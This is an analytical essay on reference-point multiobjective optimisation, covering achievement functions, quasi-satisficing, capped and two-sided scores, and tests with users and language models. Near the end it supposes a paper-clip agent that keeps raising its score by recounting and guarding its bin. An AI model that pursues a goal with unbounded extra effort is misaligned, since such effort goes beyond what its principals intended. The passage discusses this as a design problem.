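**Lemma 2.** If a function is order-preserving and order-representing, and the reference point is an efficient attainable outcome, then that outcome has the highest score, which is zero.

An outcome exactly at the reference point scores zero. It meets every aspiration, so it scores at least zero. If it scored more than zero, then by continuity an outcome slightly worse in every objective would also have a positive score, which is impossible because that outcome misses every aspiration.

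Because the reference point is efficient, no attainable outcome dominates it, and so none can score above zero. An outcome that did would meet every aspiration, because the function is order-representing. It would also differ from the reference point, which scores zero, so it would exceed at least one aspiration and dominate the reference point.

Wierzbicki proved a version for order-approximating functions such as the prototype. The argument is nearly the same, but it needs the stronger assumption that no attainable outcome lies in the slightly wider region where scores can be positive. For ε = 0.01, this means that no exchange better than 101 to 1 is available. The best exchange among the efficient options in the table is the move from C to B, which gains two points for each point lost. The method therefore returns B, C, D or E, with a score of zero, when a user asks for exactly what that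 option offers. The assumption fails for B if a seventh option at (120,5) is added, so a request for (6,6) then returns the new option.

A user can therefore get any efficient outcome by moving only the reference point, as long as no trade-off available at that outcome is steeper than the bound. This is why Wierzbicki could treat the optimisation specialist's other choices as secondary.

By 1998 Wierzbicki had added that small changes in the aspirations produce only small changes in the result, except where the set of efficient outcomes has gaps. The table has such gaps. Aspirations of (4.98, 7) return C and aspirations of (5, 7) return B, so raising the first aspiration by 0.02 raises the first objective by two points and lowers the second by one.

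### Why the set of outcomes need not be convex

A set of outcomes is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. The set of outcomes in the table is not convex, since an equal mixture of B and E would give (4,7.5), which no option produces. Each proof only compares two attainable outcomes, without mixing them.

The theory of weighted sums does need convexity. Some set of weights selects an efficient outcome only if a straight line can be drawn through that outcome with no other outcome on the better side. C lies directly below the mixture at (4,7.5), so no such line exists and no positive weights select C.

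Lemma 2 uses a right angle instead of a straight line, with its corner at C and its sides running upwards and to the right. No other option lies inside the angle or on its sides, because any option there would dominate C. The same is true of a right angle placed at any other efficient outcome, whatever the shape of the rest of the set.

This matters wherever choices are all or nothing, as in assigning orders to couriers. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a system in which a language model turns a user's plain-language requests into settings for such functions, and applies it to courier assignments at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. Ceyhan notes that suitable achievement functions can reach every efficient outcome if the solver finds the exact optimum. The lemmas also depend on this condition, since a solver that stops early can return A to a user who asked for (4,4), although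 B scores higher.

### Reading attainability from the sign

Because zero has a fixed meaning, the highest score also shows whether the aspirations were realistic. For the plain minimum, the test works as follows.

| Highest score | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | No option meets every aspiration | (7,7), highest score −1 |
| Zero | Some option meets every aspiration, but none exceeds them all | (4,7), highest score 0 |
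| Positive | Some option exceeds every aspiration | (4,4), highest score 2 |

This follows because the lowest of several differences is positive exactly when all of them are. Wierzbicki pointed out that weighted sums and ordinary utility functions cannot provide this test. If the user also sets reservation levels, the score has two thresholds, 0 for the reservation levels and 1 for the aspirations.

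Under the plain minimum, the highest score can be zero even when the user could get more than they asked for. Suppose the user asks for (6,5). F matches this exactly, and B matches the first aspiration and exceeds the second by one point. Both score zero, which suggests that the aspirations are only just attainable, even though B is better. With the sum added, B scores 0.01, and the positive score correctly shows that the user can do better than (6,5).

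The test also assumes that the solver has found the true maximum. Under the plain minimum, a positive score is reliable even after an incomplete search, because the option with that score exceeds every aspiration. A negative score after an incomplete search does not show that the aspirations are out of reach, since the solver may have missed a better option.

### Where the sign misleads

The sum that corrects the result for (6,5) causes a different error. Suppose the user asks for (6.02, 3.5). B misses the first aspiration by 0.02. D is the only option that reaches the first aspiration, but it has only 3 in the second objective. The request is therefore unattainable. But B exceeds the second aspiration by 2.5, so it scores

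−0.02 + 0.01 × (2.5 − 0.02) = 0.0048.

This is the highest score, and its positive sign wrongly suggests that an option can exceed the aspirations. For (6.02, 3.98), which is also unattainable, the highest score is exactly zero.

In 1980 Wierzbicki gave the test only for order-representing functions, for which it is exact. In his 1998 paper he draws the same conclusions from a function that includes the sum, and takes a highest score of zero to mean that the levels are attainable. The request for (6.02, 3.98) shows that a highest score of zero does not always mean this.

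The error is usually small, and a negative result is always correct. An option that meets every aspiration has no negative differences, so it scores at least zero. So if the highest score is negative, no option meets them all. With two objectives, the test can miss a shortfall only if the shortfall is at most 1/101 of the surplus in the other objective. If that surplus is at most 6 points, the shortfall is less than 0.06. Forest planners could ignore an error of that size in projected income, but an engineer might not accept it in a safety limit.

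Checking the returned option against the aspirations only partly settles whether they are attainable. If the option meets them all, they are attainable, but if it misses one, they may or may not be. For example, B misses the aspirations (6.02, 3.5), which no option can reach, while the option at (120, 5) misses (6, 6), which B meets.

De Castro's impossibility result implies that no continuous function can have both an exact sign and guaranteed efficiency, but a function with a jump can. One such function gives each option that meets every aspiration the sum of its surpluses, and gives every other option a negative score that rises as any objective improves. A dominating outcome then always scores higher, and the sign always shows correctly whether an option meets every aspiration. But an option that narrowly misses an aspiration ranks below every option that meets them all, however much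 it offers on the other objectives.

The method in Luque and Ruiz's distance paper has a similar effect but involves solving up to two problems. The first considers only options that meet every aspiration and maximises their combined surplus. If no option does, the aspirations are unattainable, and a second problem minimises the combined shortfall. For (4,4), options A, B, C and F qualify, and the first problem returns B. For (6.02, 3.5), no option qualifies. B and F then tie, because each falls short by 0.02 and surpluses don't count in the second problem. Luque and colleagues prove that the first problem always gives an efficient outcome. The second guarantees only weak efficiency unless the analyst adds a small sum term to it.

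The version of the prototype that lets ε shrink to zero also allows an exact test. It maximises the plain minimum first, so the analyst can check its sign before using the sum to break any ties.

### The 2025 formalisation

In July 2025, de Castro wrote that the literature contained no formal proofs of the basic properties of achievement functions, and set out to supply them. The paper deals with the conflict over the sign by widening the definition of an order-representing function. Wierzbicki's definition uses the right-angled cone of outcomes that meet every aspiration, while de Castro allows any cone that contains it, such as the prototype's slightly wider one.

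The sign is then exact again, but it now shows whether an outcome lies inside the wider angle, on its edge or outside it. B's score of 0.0048 against (6.02, 3.5) is correct in this sense, because B's surplus is 125 times its shortfall and the angle includes every outcome whose surplus is more than 101 times its shortfall.

| Result | 1980 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Every maximum is efficient or weakly efficient | Lemma 1, with a reference to Debreu but no proof | Proved, with a separate result for a single top scorer |
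| An efficient reference point comes back with score zero | Lemma 2, with a proof | Proved for a choice among several reference points |
| The sign of the score locates an outcome | Part of the definition, for the right angle | Proved for any suitable cone |
| Exact representation conflicts with guaranteed efficiency | Described as easy to show | Proved |

De Castro's statement that formal proofs were missing is too strong. Wierzbicki's 1980 paper proves Lemma 2, and de Castro cites its published version. De Castro also cites the paper by Helfrich and colleagues, which proves the weakly efficient half of Lemma 1. *A Unified Characterization of Nonlinear Scalarizing Functionals in Optimization* (2021) proves that a geometric condition is equivalent to order representation for a broad class of functions. De Castro has a better case in saying that later authors usually kept order preservation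 and neglected order representation, since without order representation a score has no fixed relation to what the user asked for.

The paper's main new idea is to let the computer choose the reference point as well as the outcome. This could help a group whose members have different aspirations, or one person who is unsure what to aim for. In de Castro's example, the user wants to minimise two objectives and has three candidate reference points, none attainable. The best available outcomes miss the candidates by 2.0, 0.35 and 1.21 in the worse objective. The program selects the candidate with the smallest miss, (−2,1), and returns an outcome of about (−1.65, 1.35).

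Lemma 2 carries over only if every candidate is at least as good as some efficient outcome, so that no option can exceed a candidate in every objective. With the six options, the candidates (4,7) and (4,4) violate this condition. The best score against (4,7) is 0, from C, and the best score against (4,4) is 2.04, from B, so the program selects (4,4). Lowering the aspirations always raises the score, so a program that can choose among aspirations of different difficulty will tend to choose easy ones.

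## What quasi-satisficing means and who decides when to stop

The method always improves on an aspiration when it can, but its users eventually stop, often after a few rounds. Wierzbicki reconciles the two with a model of an office in which one person sets the targets and others do the planning.

### The boss and the staff

In the model that Wierzbicki proposed in 1980, a boss states aspiration levels for several objectives and asks a staff to prepare one or more plans. The staff studies the possible actions, checks whether the levels are attainable and proposes detailed plans. The boss either accepts a plan or changes the aspirations and asks again. The model rests on four assumptions:

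1. The boss and the staff have the same objectives in mind and agree on what counts as an improvement in each. They may disagree about which objectives matter most.
2. The boss is consistent, and never prefers a plan that is worse in one objective and equal in all the others.
3. The staff is dedicated and efficient. It also wants more of every objective, and it proposes only efficient plans.
4. The staff takes the aspiration levels seriously and tries to reach them.

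The objectives can include resources such as money and time. The aspiration level for each is the amount the boss has allocated, so a plan that costs less than the budget or finishes before the deadline counts as an improvement.

Under the fourth assumption, the staff's task depends on whether plans can reach or exceed the aspirations. If the aspirations are out of reach, the staff gets as close as it can and decides for itself what "close" means. If an efficient plan matches them exactly, the staff must propose that plan, though it may add others. If plans can exceed them, the staff chooses among the better plans by its own preferences. Wierzbicki adds that the staff should not bother the boss with too many questions about how to allocate the surplus.

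The staff has more choice when the boss asks for less. In the table of six options, all four efficient ones (B, C, D and E) meet a request for (2,3), so the staff may propose any of them. A request for (4,4) leaves only B and C, and a request for (5,4) leaves only B. The prototype function picks B for all three requests because it favours an even surplus. A staff that cared mainly about the second objective would answer the first request with E, at (2,9), and would still satisfy all four assumptions.

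Wierzbicki anticipated the objection that people in organisations satisfice mainly because they have no time to optimise, so one should not assume that the staff always finds an efficient plan. He answered that one can define efficiency relative to the time the staff has. He added that the staff only has to avoid proposing plans it could clearly improve, and the boss can look for the best plan for the whole organisation by changing the aspirations.

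The first part of this answer is a large concession for a human staff, because the best plan they can find by the deadline may still be dominated. It is a much smaller one for a computer with a linear model, which can usually find a true maximum quickly. Wierzbicki accepted that real staff bargain and real bosses are inconsistent. He meant the model partly as a blueprint for software, in which the user is the boss and the planning model, achievement function and solver together are the staff.

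### Two senses of the word

The 1980 paper calls this arrangement satisficing. The later term, quasi-satisficing, has two senses: one describes the boss and the other describes the staff.

The method's developers defined quasi-satisficing in the first sense in 1988, as a way for a person to make decisions. The person knows the objectives, the approximate range of each, and their own aspirations. As long as outcomes fall short of the aspirations, the person maximises. Once the aspirations are attainable, the person may continue to an efficient outcome or stop for a good reason, such as reaching a cooperative solution with other parties. Someone who asks for (4,4), learns about B and knowingly settles for A can be quasi-satisficing in this sense.

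In the second sense, the program has no such choice. Wierzbicki wrote in 1998 that satisficing describes how people decide, while quasi-satisficing describes how a program should help them. He compared the program to a perfect staff. When the aspirations can be exceeded, a staff that followed Simon's model would stop working, but the perfect staff would keep improving the plan. He thought that only a computer program could behave this way all the time. *The Reference Point Method with Lexicographic Min-Ordering of Individual Achievements*, by Ogryczak, also uses "quasi-satisficing" for a procedure that keeps optimising after it reaches the target.

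Ogryczak and Lahoda call the approach a compromise between strict satisficing and optimisation, and they show that it differs little from goal programming. Goal programming never gives a deviation a negative weight, but they give one to deviations in the good direction. With goals at (4,4) and a weight of −1 on overshooting, A's largest weighted deviation is still 0 but B's changes from 2 to −2, so minimising the largest weighted deviation now selects B instead of A.

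The compromise is lopsided, since the program behaves purely as an optimiser once the aspirations are attainable.

Wierzbicki said the perfect staff should not try to outguess the boss by modeling the boss's preferences. If the aspirations are attainable without surplus, the staff works out how to reach them and does not argue for a different balance unless the boss asks. So it improves a plan only in ways that the staff and the boss already accept as improvements.

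The two senses are compatible as long as a person and a program share the work, because a program that always improves can serve a person who sometimes stops. If a single system did both jobs in the second sense, it would never stop, even where the first sense allows it to.

### The case for always improving

Suppose a user asks for (4,4) and a program returns A, although B is two points better in both objectives. If the user has listed everything that matters, nothing else can count in favour of A, so the user has no reason to accept it. In 1988 the developers adopted the axiom that someone who is certain of having listed all the relevant outcomes has no rational reason to be satisfied with an inefficient one.

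A user who still prefers A must therefore care about something missing from the list. The developers suggested that the user add the missing objective or, if the model does not contain it, ask the program to keep an existing objective near a given level instead of maximising it.

They also argued that a program that returns A without mentioning B leaves the user misinformed. People satisfice either because they cannot maximise or because they choose not to. If the problem is too complex for them, the software removes that obstacle, since it already contains a model of the problem and a solver. If they choose not to maximise, they should know how much they are giving up. A user may still stop at A, but should do so consciously.

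This second argument holds even if the list is incomplete, because a user with an unlisted reason to prefer A loses little by hearing about B. But it only justifies telling the user about B. A program could, without misleading the user, return A with a note that B is better in both objectives. Reference-point methods return B alone, so a user who would have preferred A may never see it.

ParetoChat, the language-model interface that Ceyhan describes, is more permissive. Users can set both upper and lower limits on an objective, which can lead to dominated proposals. They can ask whether another option dominates the current one, but they have to think of asking. In a test with 449 orders and 284 couriers, ParetoChat's fifth proposal had the same delivery delay and travel time to pickups as its fourth, but 10 minutes of pickup delay instead of 4. The company's solver does not guarantee an optimum.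 ParetoChat checks whether a new proposal repeats an earlier one, but not whether an earlier one dominates it.

### When the list is incomplete

The axiom applies only to a complete list, and the developers complained that decision analysts often fail to stress this. They gave two good reasons for stopping at an inefficient outcome.

One reason to stop at the aspiration involves other people. When several parties decide independently, each may be uncertain about what the others want, or unwilling to include it in the model. A country that shares a river might meet its own water targets and leave the rest to its neighbour, even though its planning model counts the unused water as a loss. The country has a sound reason to stop, but the model's objectives don't include it.

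The other reason is that users learn as they go. At the start, they are often unsure what they want, and they should expect to make mistakes in choosing objectives and aspirations. In an example from Wierzbicki's 1998 paper, a designer used a computer model to choose the dimensions of a gear. The designer first picked aspiration levels arbitrarily and asked the program to match them as closely as possible without trying to beat them, but no design came near. The designer then took the levels from published data on a similar model, and the program matched them almost exactly.

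The resulting design was inefficient, but the purpose at this stage was to test the model, and a program that beat the published figures would have made the comparison harder. The designer then relaxed the limits and let the program improve the design, and it found one that was better in both objectives.

The developers did not accept the traditional reason for satisficing, that further search is costly. They argued that a user who cares about the cost of calculation or information can assess it and treat it as one more outcome. This works if the user can predict the cost and has some idea of what the search will find. It doesn't much help Simon's house seller, who cannot predict future offers.

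A solver uses only the objectives in its model, so it cannot determine whether that list is complete. Ceyhan acknowledges that ParetoChat assumes its objectives cover everything relevant to the decision and does not systematically detect hidden ones. If improving the listed objectives makes an unlisted one worse, the policy of always improving can do harm.

### A session with the program

In practice, the boss and the staff exchange several rounds of requests and proposals. The six options are enough to show a whole session that uses the prototype function with ε = 0.01 and follows the procedure from Wierzbicki's 1980 paper.

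The user first learns that the objectives can reach 8 and 9 when maximised separately, and cautiously asks for (2,2). The program returns B, at (6,6), a straight-line distance of 5.66 from the request. The program then raises each aspiration in turn by this distance and solves the problem again.

| Request | Reference point | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The user's first request | (2, 2) | B (6,6) |
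| First aspiration raised by 5.66 | (7.66, 2) | D (8,3) |
| Second aspiration raised by 5.66 | (2, 7.66) | E (2,9) |
| The user's second request | (4, 7.5) | C (4,7) |

From the first three proposals, the user learns that moving from B to D gains two points in the first objective and loses three in the second, while moving from B to E gains three in the second and loses four in the first. The user would like more of the second objective than B offers but finds E too extreme, so asks for the point halfway between them, (4,7.5). No option produces that outcome, so the program returns C, which is half a point short in the second objective. Because C is so close to the request, the program now shifts the aspirations by only half a point. Both of the extra runs return C again, and the user accepts it.

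Nothing in the procedure made the session end there. In 1980, Wierzbicki noted that one can restrict how the user changes the aspirations so that the proposals converge on the outcome the user values most. He considered such refinements secondary because, in practice, users themselves satisfice and "choose one of the generated alternatives soon".

By 1998 he was advising users to take their time. He presented the method mainly as a way to learn what a model can do, and wrote that "if we want to learn, we must postpone choice". If the user postpones it for long enough, the choice may become self-evident. He even thought a user's inconsistency was valuable for learning. This need not conflict with the consistent boss of 1980, who only had to prefer more of each objective to less and could change the balance between them from one request to the next.

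### What the user can control

Wierzbicki concluded from Lemma 2 that the boss fully controls the organisation, whatever the staff prefers, because the boss can get any efficient plan within the trade-off bound by asking for it. A staff that prefers D can propose it when the boss asks for (2,3), but has to propose C when the boss asks for (4,7). Ogryczak proved the same result for the version that compares the lowest scores first, then the second-lowest, and so on. That version has no trade-off bound, so the user can reach every efficient outcome.

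However, the user can only ask for an outcome by name if they know it exists. After the first round of the session above, the user knew about B, D and E but not C. They found C by aiming roughly at a gap, and Lemma 2 does not show how many attempts this would take with millions of options and a dozen objectives.

The boss can also use the aspirations only to decide which efficient plan the staff proposes. The staff never proposes A, whatever the boss requests, because B dominates A. So the boss cannot use the aspirations to tell the staff to leave a surplus alone. A boss who wants A has to change the list of objectives, or reject the proposal and choose A without the staff's help.

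### How people stop

Researchers tested three interactive programs on 164 economics and business students at the University of Málaga. Each student used one program to look for a good balance between economic, social and environmental objectives. Fifty-six students used a reference-point method, which returned four proposals per request. Another 44 used NIMBUS, in which the user looks at the current outcome and says which objectives should improve and which may get worse. The other 64 used E-NAUTILUS, which starts from a poor outcome and improves all the objectives step by step, so the user never has to give anything up.

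The researchers then asked the students why they had stopped, and sorted the written answers.

| Program | Students | Found a satisfactory outcome | Completed the planned steps | Failure or other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-point method | 56 | 40 (71%) | – | 16 (29%) |
| NIMBUS | 44 | 40 (91%) | – | 4 (9%) |
| E-NAUTILUS | 64 | 50 (78%) | 8 (13%) | 6 (9%) |

About 36 per cent of the reference-point users stopped before the fourth round. Among the 16 who gave other reasons, one complained that the program did not work well and that nothing changed the results. In principle, these students could have reached almost any efficient outcome by moving the reference point, but some evidently did not manage to steer the program. Only 7 of the 56 reference-point users said that their final outcome resembled the one they had first imagined, compared with 17 of the 44 NIMBUS users and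 26 of the 64 E-NAUTILUS users.

The researchers' category of 40 satisfied students is too broad to equate with satisficers, because it includes people who had reached their goal as well as people who had found a good enough compromise. Some students also said that they had found the option that suited them best, which is what an optimiser would say. Since the reference-point method proposes only efficient outcomes, none of these students could turn down an improvement on one objective that made no other objective worse. By stopping, they gave up the chance of finding a balance they liked better. They also had little at stake in a classroom exercise of about 45 minutes, so a planner with a real budget might go on for longer.

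Ceyhan cites the decision researchers Pekka Korhonen and Jyrki Wallenius, who reported in 1997 that interactive sessions often end after only a few rounds. They suggested that users may be satisfied, tired, or more sensitive to losses than to gains. Sensitivity to losses matters particularly in reference-point methods because once a user reaches an efficient outcome, any move that improves one objective makes another worse. A user who dislikes losses may therefore stay with the first proposal, which depends heavily on how the staff's formula divides the surplus when the aspirations are modest. Korhonen and Wallenius also found that the final choice can depend on where the session starts and which alternatives the user sees along the way.

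### Taking the person out

Experiments with people are expensive, so some researchers have replaced the user with a program. Ceyhan used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A formula hidden from the model assigned a value to every outcome, and the model learned the value of each outcome it received. It could make up to 15 requests.

With a reference-point method, the language model stopped after an average of six to eight requests, depending on the type of problem. It found the most valuable outcome in 103 of 240 runs. Its final choices were still good, since for every type of problem the average loss was less than 3 per cent of the difference in value between the best and worst efficient outcomes. This behaviour looks much like satisficing, although nobody had told the model what level of value to regard as good enough.

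Ceyhan then changed one instruction in a related test, where the language model made its requests through ParetoChat. The new instruction was to carry out at least 15 rounds.

| Problem | Average requests before | Average requests after | Best outcome found before | Best outcome found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three objectives | 7.5 | 13.4 | 1 of 30 runs | 9 of 30 runs |
| Four objectives | 7.1 | 14.1 | 5 of 30 runs | 7 of 30 runs |

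A single sentence in the language model's instructions nearly doubled the length of the search. When a language model decides when to stop, the person who writes its instructions has a large influence on that decision.

Chen, Miettinen and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing reference point based interactive multiobjective optimization methods*, built an artificial decision maker without a language model. It first explores by finding the largest gap between neighbouring outcomes it has already seen and setting its next reference point to look for an outcome in that gap. After seeing B, D and E, it would aim between B and E, where C lies, because they are further apart than B and D. It then refines by picking the outcome it prefers and searching nearby, using a utility function to judge the results.

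The reference points in this system are no longer aspirations in Simon's sense. They direct the search, but the system does not accept an outcome just because it reaches one of them. Chen and colleagues designed the system to compare methods, so this is not a defect. But it means a program can use a reference-point method from start to finish without any level that counts as good enough.

A company can also involve people earlier and leave the final decision to software. Just Eat Takeaway's live software assigns couriers on a regular schedule, using weighted sums or strict priorities that the company has set in advance. ParetoChat helps staff choose those settings by trying them out on past cases. People decide what is acceptable when they choose the settings, and the solver then optimises each new case. The work could be divided the same way with reference points, which the live software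 does not use.

Suppose a reference-point program carries out its first proposal without asking anyone. The aspirations still influence which efficient outcome it chooses, and if the slope above them is low enough, it will prioritize meeting them over pursuing a surplus elsewhere. But in Simon's account, reaching the aspiration ends the search, while in the office model only the boss can end it, and this program has no boss to do so.

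To make the system itself stop at the aspirations, the designer has to change how the staff searches or how its formula scores plans, for instance by giving no credit for surplus. Adding an automatic check that accepts any plan meeting the aspirations would not be enough, because the staff maximises before it submits anything and so would submit B, never A.

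## Changing the function so that it stops at the aspiration

The theory of reference-point methods already includes two ways to change the achievement function so that the score no longer rewards going past an aspiration. The designer can set the overachievement slope to zero, so that surplus earns no credit, or treat an objective as one to keep near a level, so that an overshoot counts as a failure just as a shortfall does. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki wanted users who wish to forgo maximisation to be able to modify the function, and either change lets them do so. With aspirations at (4,4), A is as good as B under the first change and better under the second.

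### Giving no credit for surplus

In the prototype function, a zero slope means replacing every positive difference with zero. The partial score becomes

min(qᵢ − q̄ᵢ, 0)

and so measures only the shortfall. A, B, C and F all meet (4,4), so their partial scores are all 0. The next table adds the small sum in two ways, with ε = 0.01. The capped sum adds up these partial scores, and the uncapped sum adds up the original differences, surpluses included.

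| Option | Outcome | Capped partial scores | Total with capped sum | Total with uncapped sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4,4) | 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | (6,6) | 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| C | (4,7) | 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| D | (8,3) | 0, −1 | −1.01 | −0.97 |
| E | (2,9) | −2, 0 | −2.02 | −1.97 |
| F | (6,5) | 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

With the capped sum, four options tie for the highest score, and they are the same four that Simon's satisficer would accept. It is therefore reasonable to call the zero slope strict satisficing, as Lewandowski and Wierzbicki did. But a solver using this function can stop at A without having to. If it finds B first, it will return B, and if it finds A first, it can keep searching and swap A for B without lowering the score. A designer who cares which of the four the solver returns has to add a separate rule for choosing among them.

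The cap makes it safe to stop early, because no option can score above 0 and any option that scores 0 is therefore a maximum. The prototype has no such ceiling, so a solver that finds A, which scores 0, still has to check for options like B, which scores 2.04. The cap therefore restores the saving in search effort that mattered to Simon's house seller, provided that the solver is written to stop when it finds a score of 0.

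The uncapped sum undoes all of this. B has a total surplus of 4, C and F have 3, and A has none, so B leads by at least ε. A smaller ε shrinks the lead but cannot reverse it. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki's formula avoids the problem because it sums the same partial scores that enter the minimum, so a zero slope caps both. But a programmer who caps the minimum and then adds the raw objective values as a tie-breaker, perhaps to keep out dominated outcomes, would restore the optimisation that the cap removed.

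The uncapped sum also restores the preference for surplus in a different form. The prototype favours an even surplus, but once the minimum is capped, only the total surplus separates options that meet every aspiration. Suppose we add an option H at (4,20), which has no surplus in the first objective. The prototype gives H a score of 0.16 and still returns B. With a capped minimum and an uncapped sum, H scores 0.16 and B only 0.04, so the program returns H.

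A very small positive slope still ranks B first, so it can't replace a slope of zero. A solver may ignore tiny differences, however. If the slope is 0.00001, B scores about 0.00002, and a solver that treats scores within 0.0001 of each other as equal might return A. But this would result only from the solver's settings, and changing the units of the objectives could reverse it.

### What the cap costs

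The cap changes nothing when there is no surplus. For (7,7) the program still returns B, and for (4,7) it still returns C.

When a request is attainable with a surplus, the capped function no longer guarantees an efficient outcome. Lemma 1 requires a function that gives a higher score to an outcome that is better in every objective, but the capped function gives A and B the same score. The program can therefore return an outcome that is not even weakly efficient. Wierzbicki's 1998 account requires the slope to be positive, whereas the 1988 text allowed it to be zero.

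The cap can also cause problems when the user's request is unattainable. Suppose the user asks for (7,5), which no option meets. B and F each fall one point short in the first objective. Both meet the second aspiration, and B exceeds it by one point, but the cap discards that surplus, so they tie at −1.01. The program may then return F although B dominates it. This is a serious drawback, because the user never asked the program to stop improving while the aspirations were out of reach. A designer could avoid it by applying the cap only after checking that some option meets every aspiration.

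The capped function improves on the prototype in one respect, which is that the sign of its highest score always shows correctly whether a request is attainable. An option scores 0 if it meets every aspiration and below 0 if it misses any. For the unattainable request (6.02, 3.5), where the prototype's highest score was wrongly positive, B now scores about −0.02. This is consistent with de Castro's proof that an exact sign conflicts with guaranteed efficiency, because the capped function no longer guarantees efficiency. The highest score doesn't show whether the aspirations are only just attainable or far too modest, because it is 0 in both cases.

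### The flat top of a fuzzy membership function

The fuzzy membership function stays at 1 above the aspiration, so it has the same flat top that a zero slope produces. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki described it as the most appropriate established tool for a user who states both levels. They used the lowest membership value across the objectives as the overall score, the simplest way to express "and" in fuzzy logic.

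They then rejected the result as "too sharp" because it did not depend on how far an outcome fell below a reservation level and gave no value to exceeding an aspiration. Their achievement function corrects both faults, so they removed the flat top on purpose, although it would have let a program stop at the aspiration.

The two faults can be fixed separately. With reservation levels of (3,3) and aspirations of (4,4), A, B, C and F all have an overall membership of 1, and D and E both have 0. The function does not distinguish D, which just reaches its reservation level in the second objective, from E, which falls one point short of its level in the first. If every option missed some reservation level, all would score 0 and the solver would have no direction to search in. A zero-slope achievement function fixes this fault but not the other. If the slope below the reservation level is twice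 the slope above it, D scores 0 and E scores −2 before the sum is added, while the four acceptable options still tie for the highest score.

This version is also concave, so it fits into the same kind of linear programme as the usual score. A designer who wants strict satisficing therefore doesn't have to solve a harder optimisation problem.

In 1998 Wierzbicki suggested that the software could still show the user membership functions on a graph, while the optimiser worked with the unrestricted achievement function. On such a graph A and B would both appear fully satisfactory, at 1, but the program would return B because the achievement function keeps rising past the aspiration.

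### Keeping an objective near a level

The second change makes the score fall on both sides of the aspiration. An objective treated in this way is called stabilised. In the units of the prototype, its partial score is

−|qᵢ − q̄ᵢ|

which is 0 at the level and negative everywhere else. The following table compares two requests. In one, the user wants both objectives kept at 4. In the other, the user wants only the first kept at 4 and wants as much as possible of the second, with an aspiration of 4. As before, ε is 0.01.

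| Option | Outcome | Both stabilised at 4 | Only the first stabilised at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4,4) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | (6,6) | −2.04 | −2.00 |
| C | (4,7) | −3.03 | 0.03 |
| D | (8,3) | −4.05 | −4.05 |
| E | (2,9) | −5.07 | −1.97 |
| F | (6,5) | −2.03 | −2.01 |

For the first request the program returns A, with no tie. The lowest partial score is now the negative of the largest deviation from the level, so the program has become a goal programme that minimises the largest deviation. For the second request it returns C, stopping at 4 in the first objective and continuing to 7 in the second. The user can thus decide for each objective whether the program should stop at the level.

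Wierzbicki scales the two sides separately, so that the score falls to −1 at either end of the objective's range. The first objective runs from 2 to 8, so with a level of 4 the lower side is two points wide and the upper side four. An undershoot of two points therefore lowers the score by 1, but an overshoot of two points lowers it by only 0.5. A user who thinks the two errors are equally bad would have to change the scaling. The score remains concave whichever scaling the designer uses, so a linear programme can represent it with one straight line for each side.

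### What counts as an improvement

The developers insisted that the program return only efficient outcomes, even when the user stabilises an objective. They could keep this rule because they redefined improvement. In Wierzbicki's definition, one outcome improves on another if it is equal in every stabilised objective, at least as good in all the others, and better in at least one of those others.

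If the user stabilises only the first objective, C improves on A, because both have 4 in the first objective and C has more of the second. B improves on F in the same way. No other two options share a value in the first objective, so B, C, D and E are efficient, as they were originally. If the user stabilises both objectives, no option can improve on any other, so all six are efficient and the program can return A without breaking the rule.

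However, the rule now excludes very little, because the new ordering does not take account of closeness to the level. With only the first objective stabilised, D, which is four points away from the level, is as efficient as C, which is exactly on it. With both stabilised, any choice would be efficient. The program returns A because of the score, not because A is efficient.

If any objective is stabilised, every attainable outcome is weakly efficient, because a stabilised objective has no direction in which to improve and so no option can improve every objective at once. Wierzbicki called weak efficiency "quite useless" in this case. In the table, when only the first objective is stabilised, A and C both have a lowest partial score of 0, because the score of a stabilised objective can never rise above 0. A and C therefore tie on the plain minimum, and C wins only because of the small sum.

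Once the first objective is on its level, each extra point of the unstabilised second objective adds only 0.01 to the score, but a large enough surplus can still lead the rule to choose an option that misses that level. For example, an option at (5,130) misses the level by one point and exceeds the second aspiration by 126, so it scores −1 + 0.01 × 125 = 0.25 and beats C. The threshold is 101 to 1, the same as for ordinary shortfalls. Stabilising an objective for safety therefore does not guarantee that it will stay at its level. Capping the score of the second objective as well would prevent the exchange, though A and C would then tie.

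### Harmless surplus and needless precision

Two-sided scores penalize an overshoot whether or not it does any harm. Suppose A becomes unavailable and the user still wants both objectives at 4. F scores −2.03 and B scores −2.04, so the program returns F, which is a point worse than B in the second objective and no better in the first. If there were also an option at (3,3), it would score −1.02 and the program would return it. The program would choose this option, which falls short of both aspirations, over B, which exceeds both, because missing by one point lowers the score less than exceeding by two.

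Wierzbicki criticised goal programming for stopping at the aspiration, but here the user chooses that behaviour deliberately. It is appropriate where too much is as bad as too little, as with the water level in a reservoir or a patient's body temperature. It also suited the gear designer who wanted to match published figures. It would make no sense for Simon's house seller, or for a ministry that would be glad to finish a project under budget.

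Another problem is that the program still maximises closeness to the level. In a model with continuous outcomes, it will prefer 4.0001 to 4.001 even if nobody could notice the difference. An agent that has to keep exactly 100 paper clips in a bin would lower its score by adding more, but it may be able to raise its expected score by recounting them or guarding the bin more closely. The score does not limit that effort unless the designer adds an objective that penalises it. A capped score has a similar weakness when outcomes are uncertain, because the agent can keep raising the probability of reaching the cap.

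Wierzbicki lets the user give a stabilised objective a lower and an upper aspiration level, which requires less precision than a single level. A, B and F lie inside the bands if both objectives have a band from 4 to 6. A score that is flat across the band leaves the three tied, so the solver can return any of them, as it can with a zero slope.

But Wierzbicki also suggested a score that rises above 1 inside the band, which still ranks acceptable options against each other. A simple example is the distance to the nearer edge of the band. A and B then each have partial scores of 0 and 0, while F has 0 and 1 because its value of 5 in the second objective is in the middle of the band. The sum puts F ahead by 0.01. B dominates F in the ordinary sense, and the user has said that 4, 5 and 6 are all acceptable, so it is hard to see what the user gains from ranking F first. A designer who wants an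 agent to stop optimizing inside the band needs the flat version.

### Homeostatic objectives for language models

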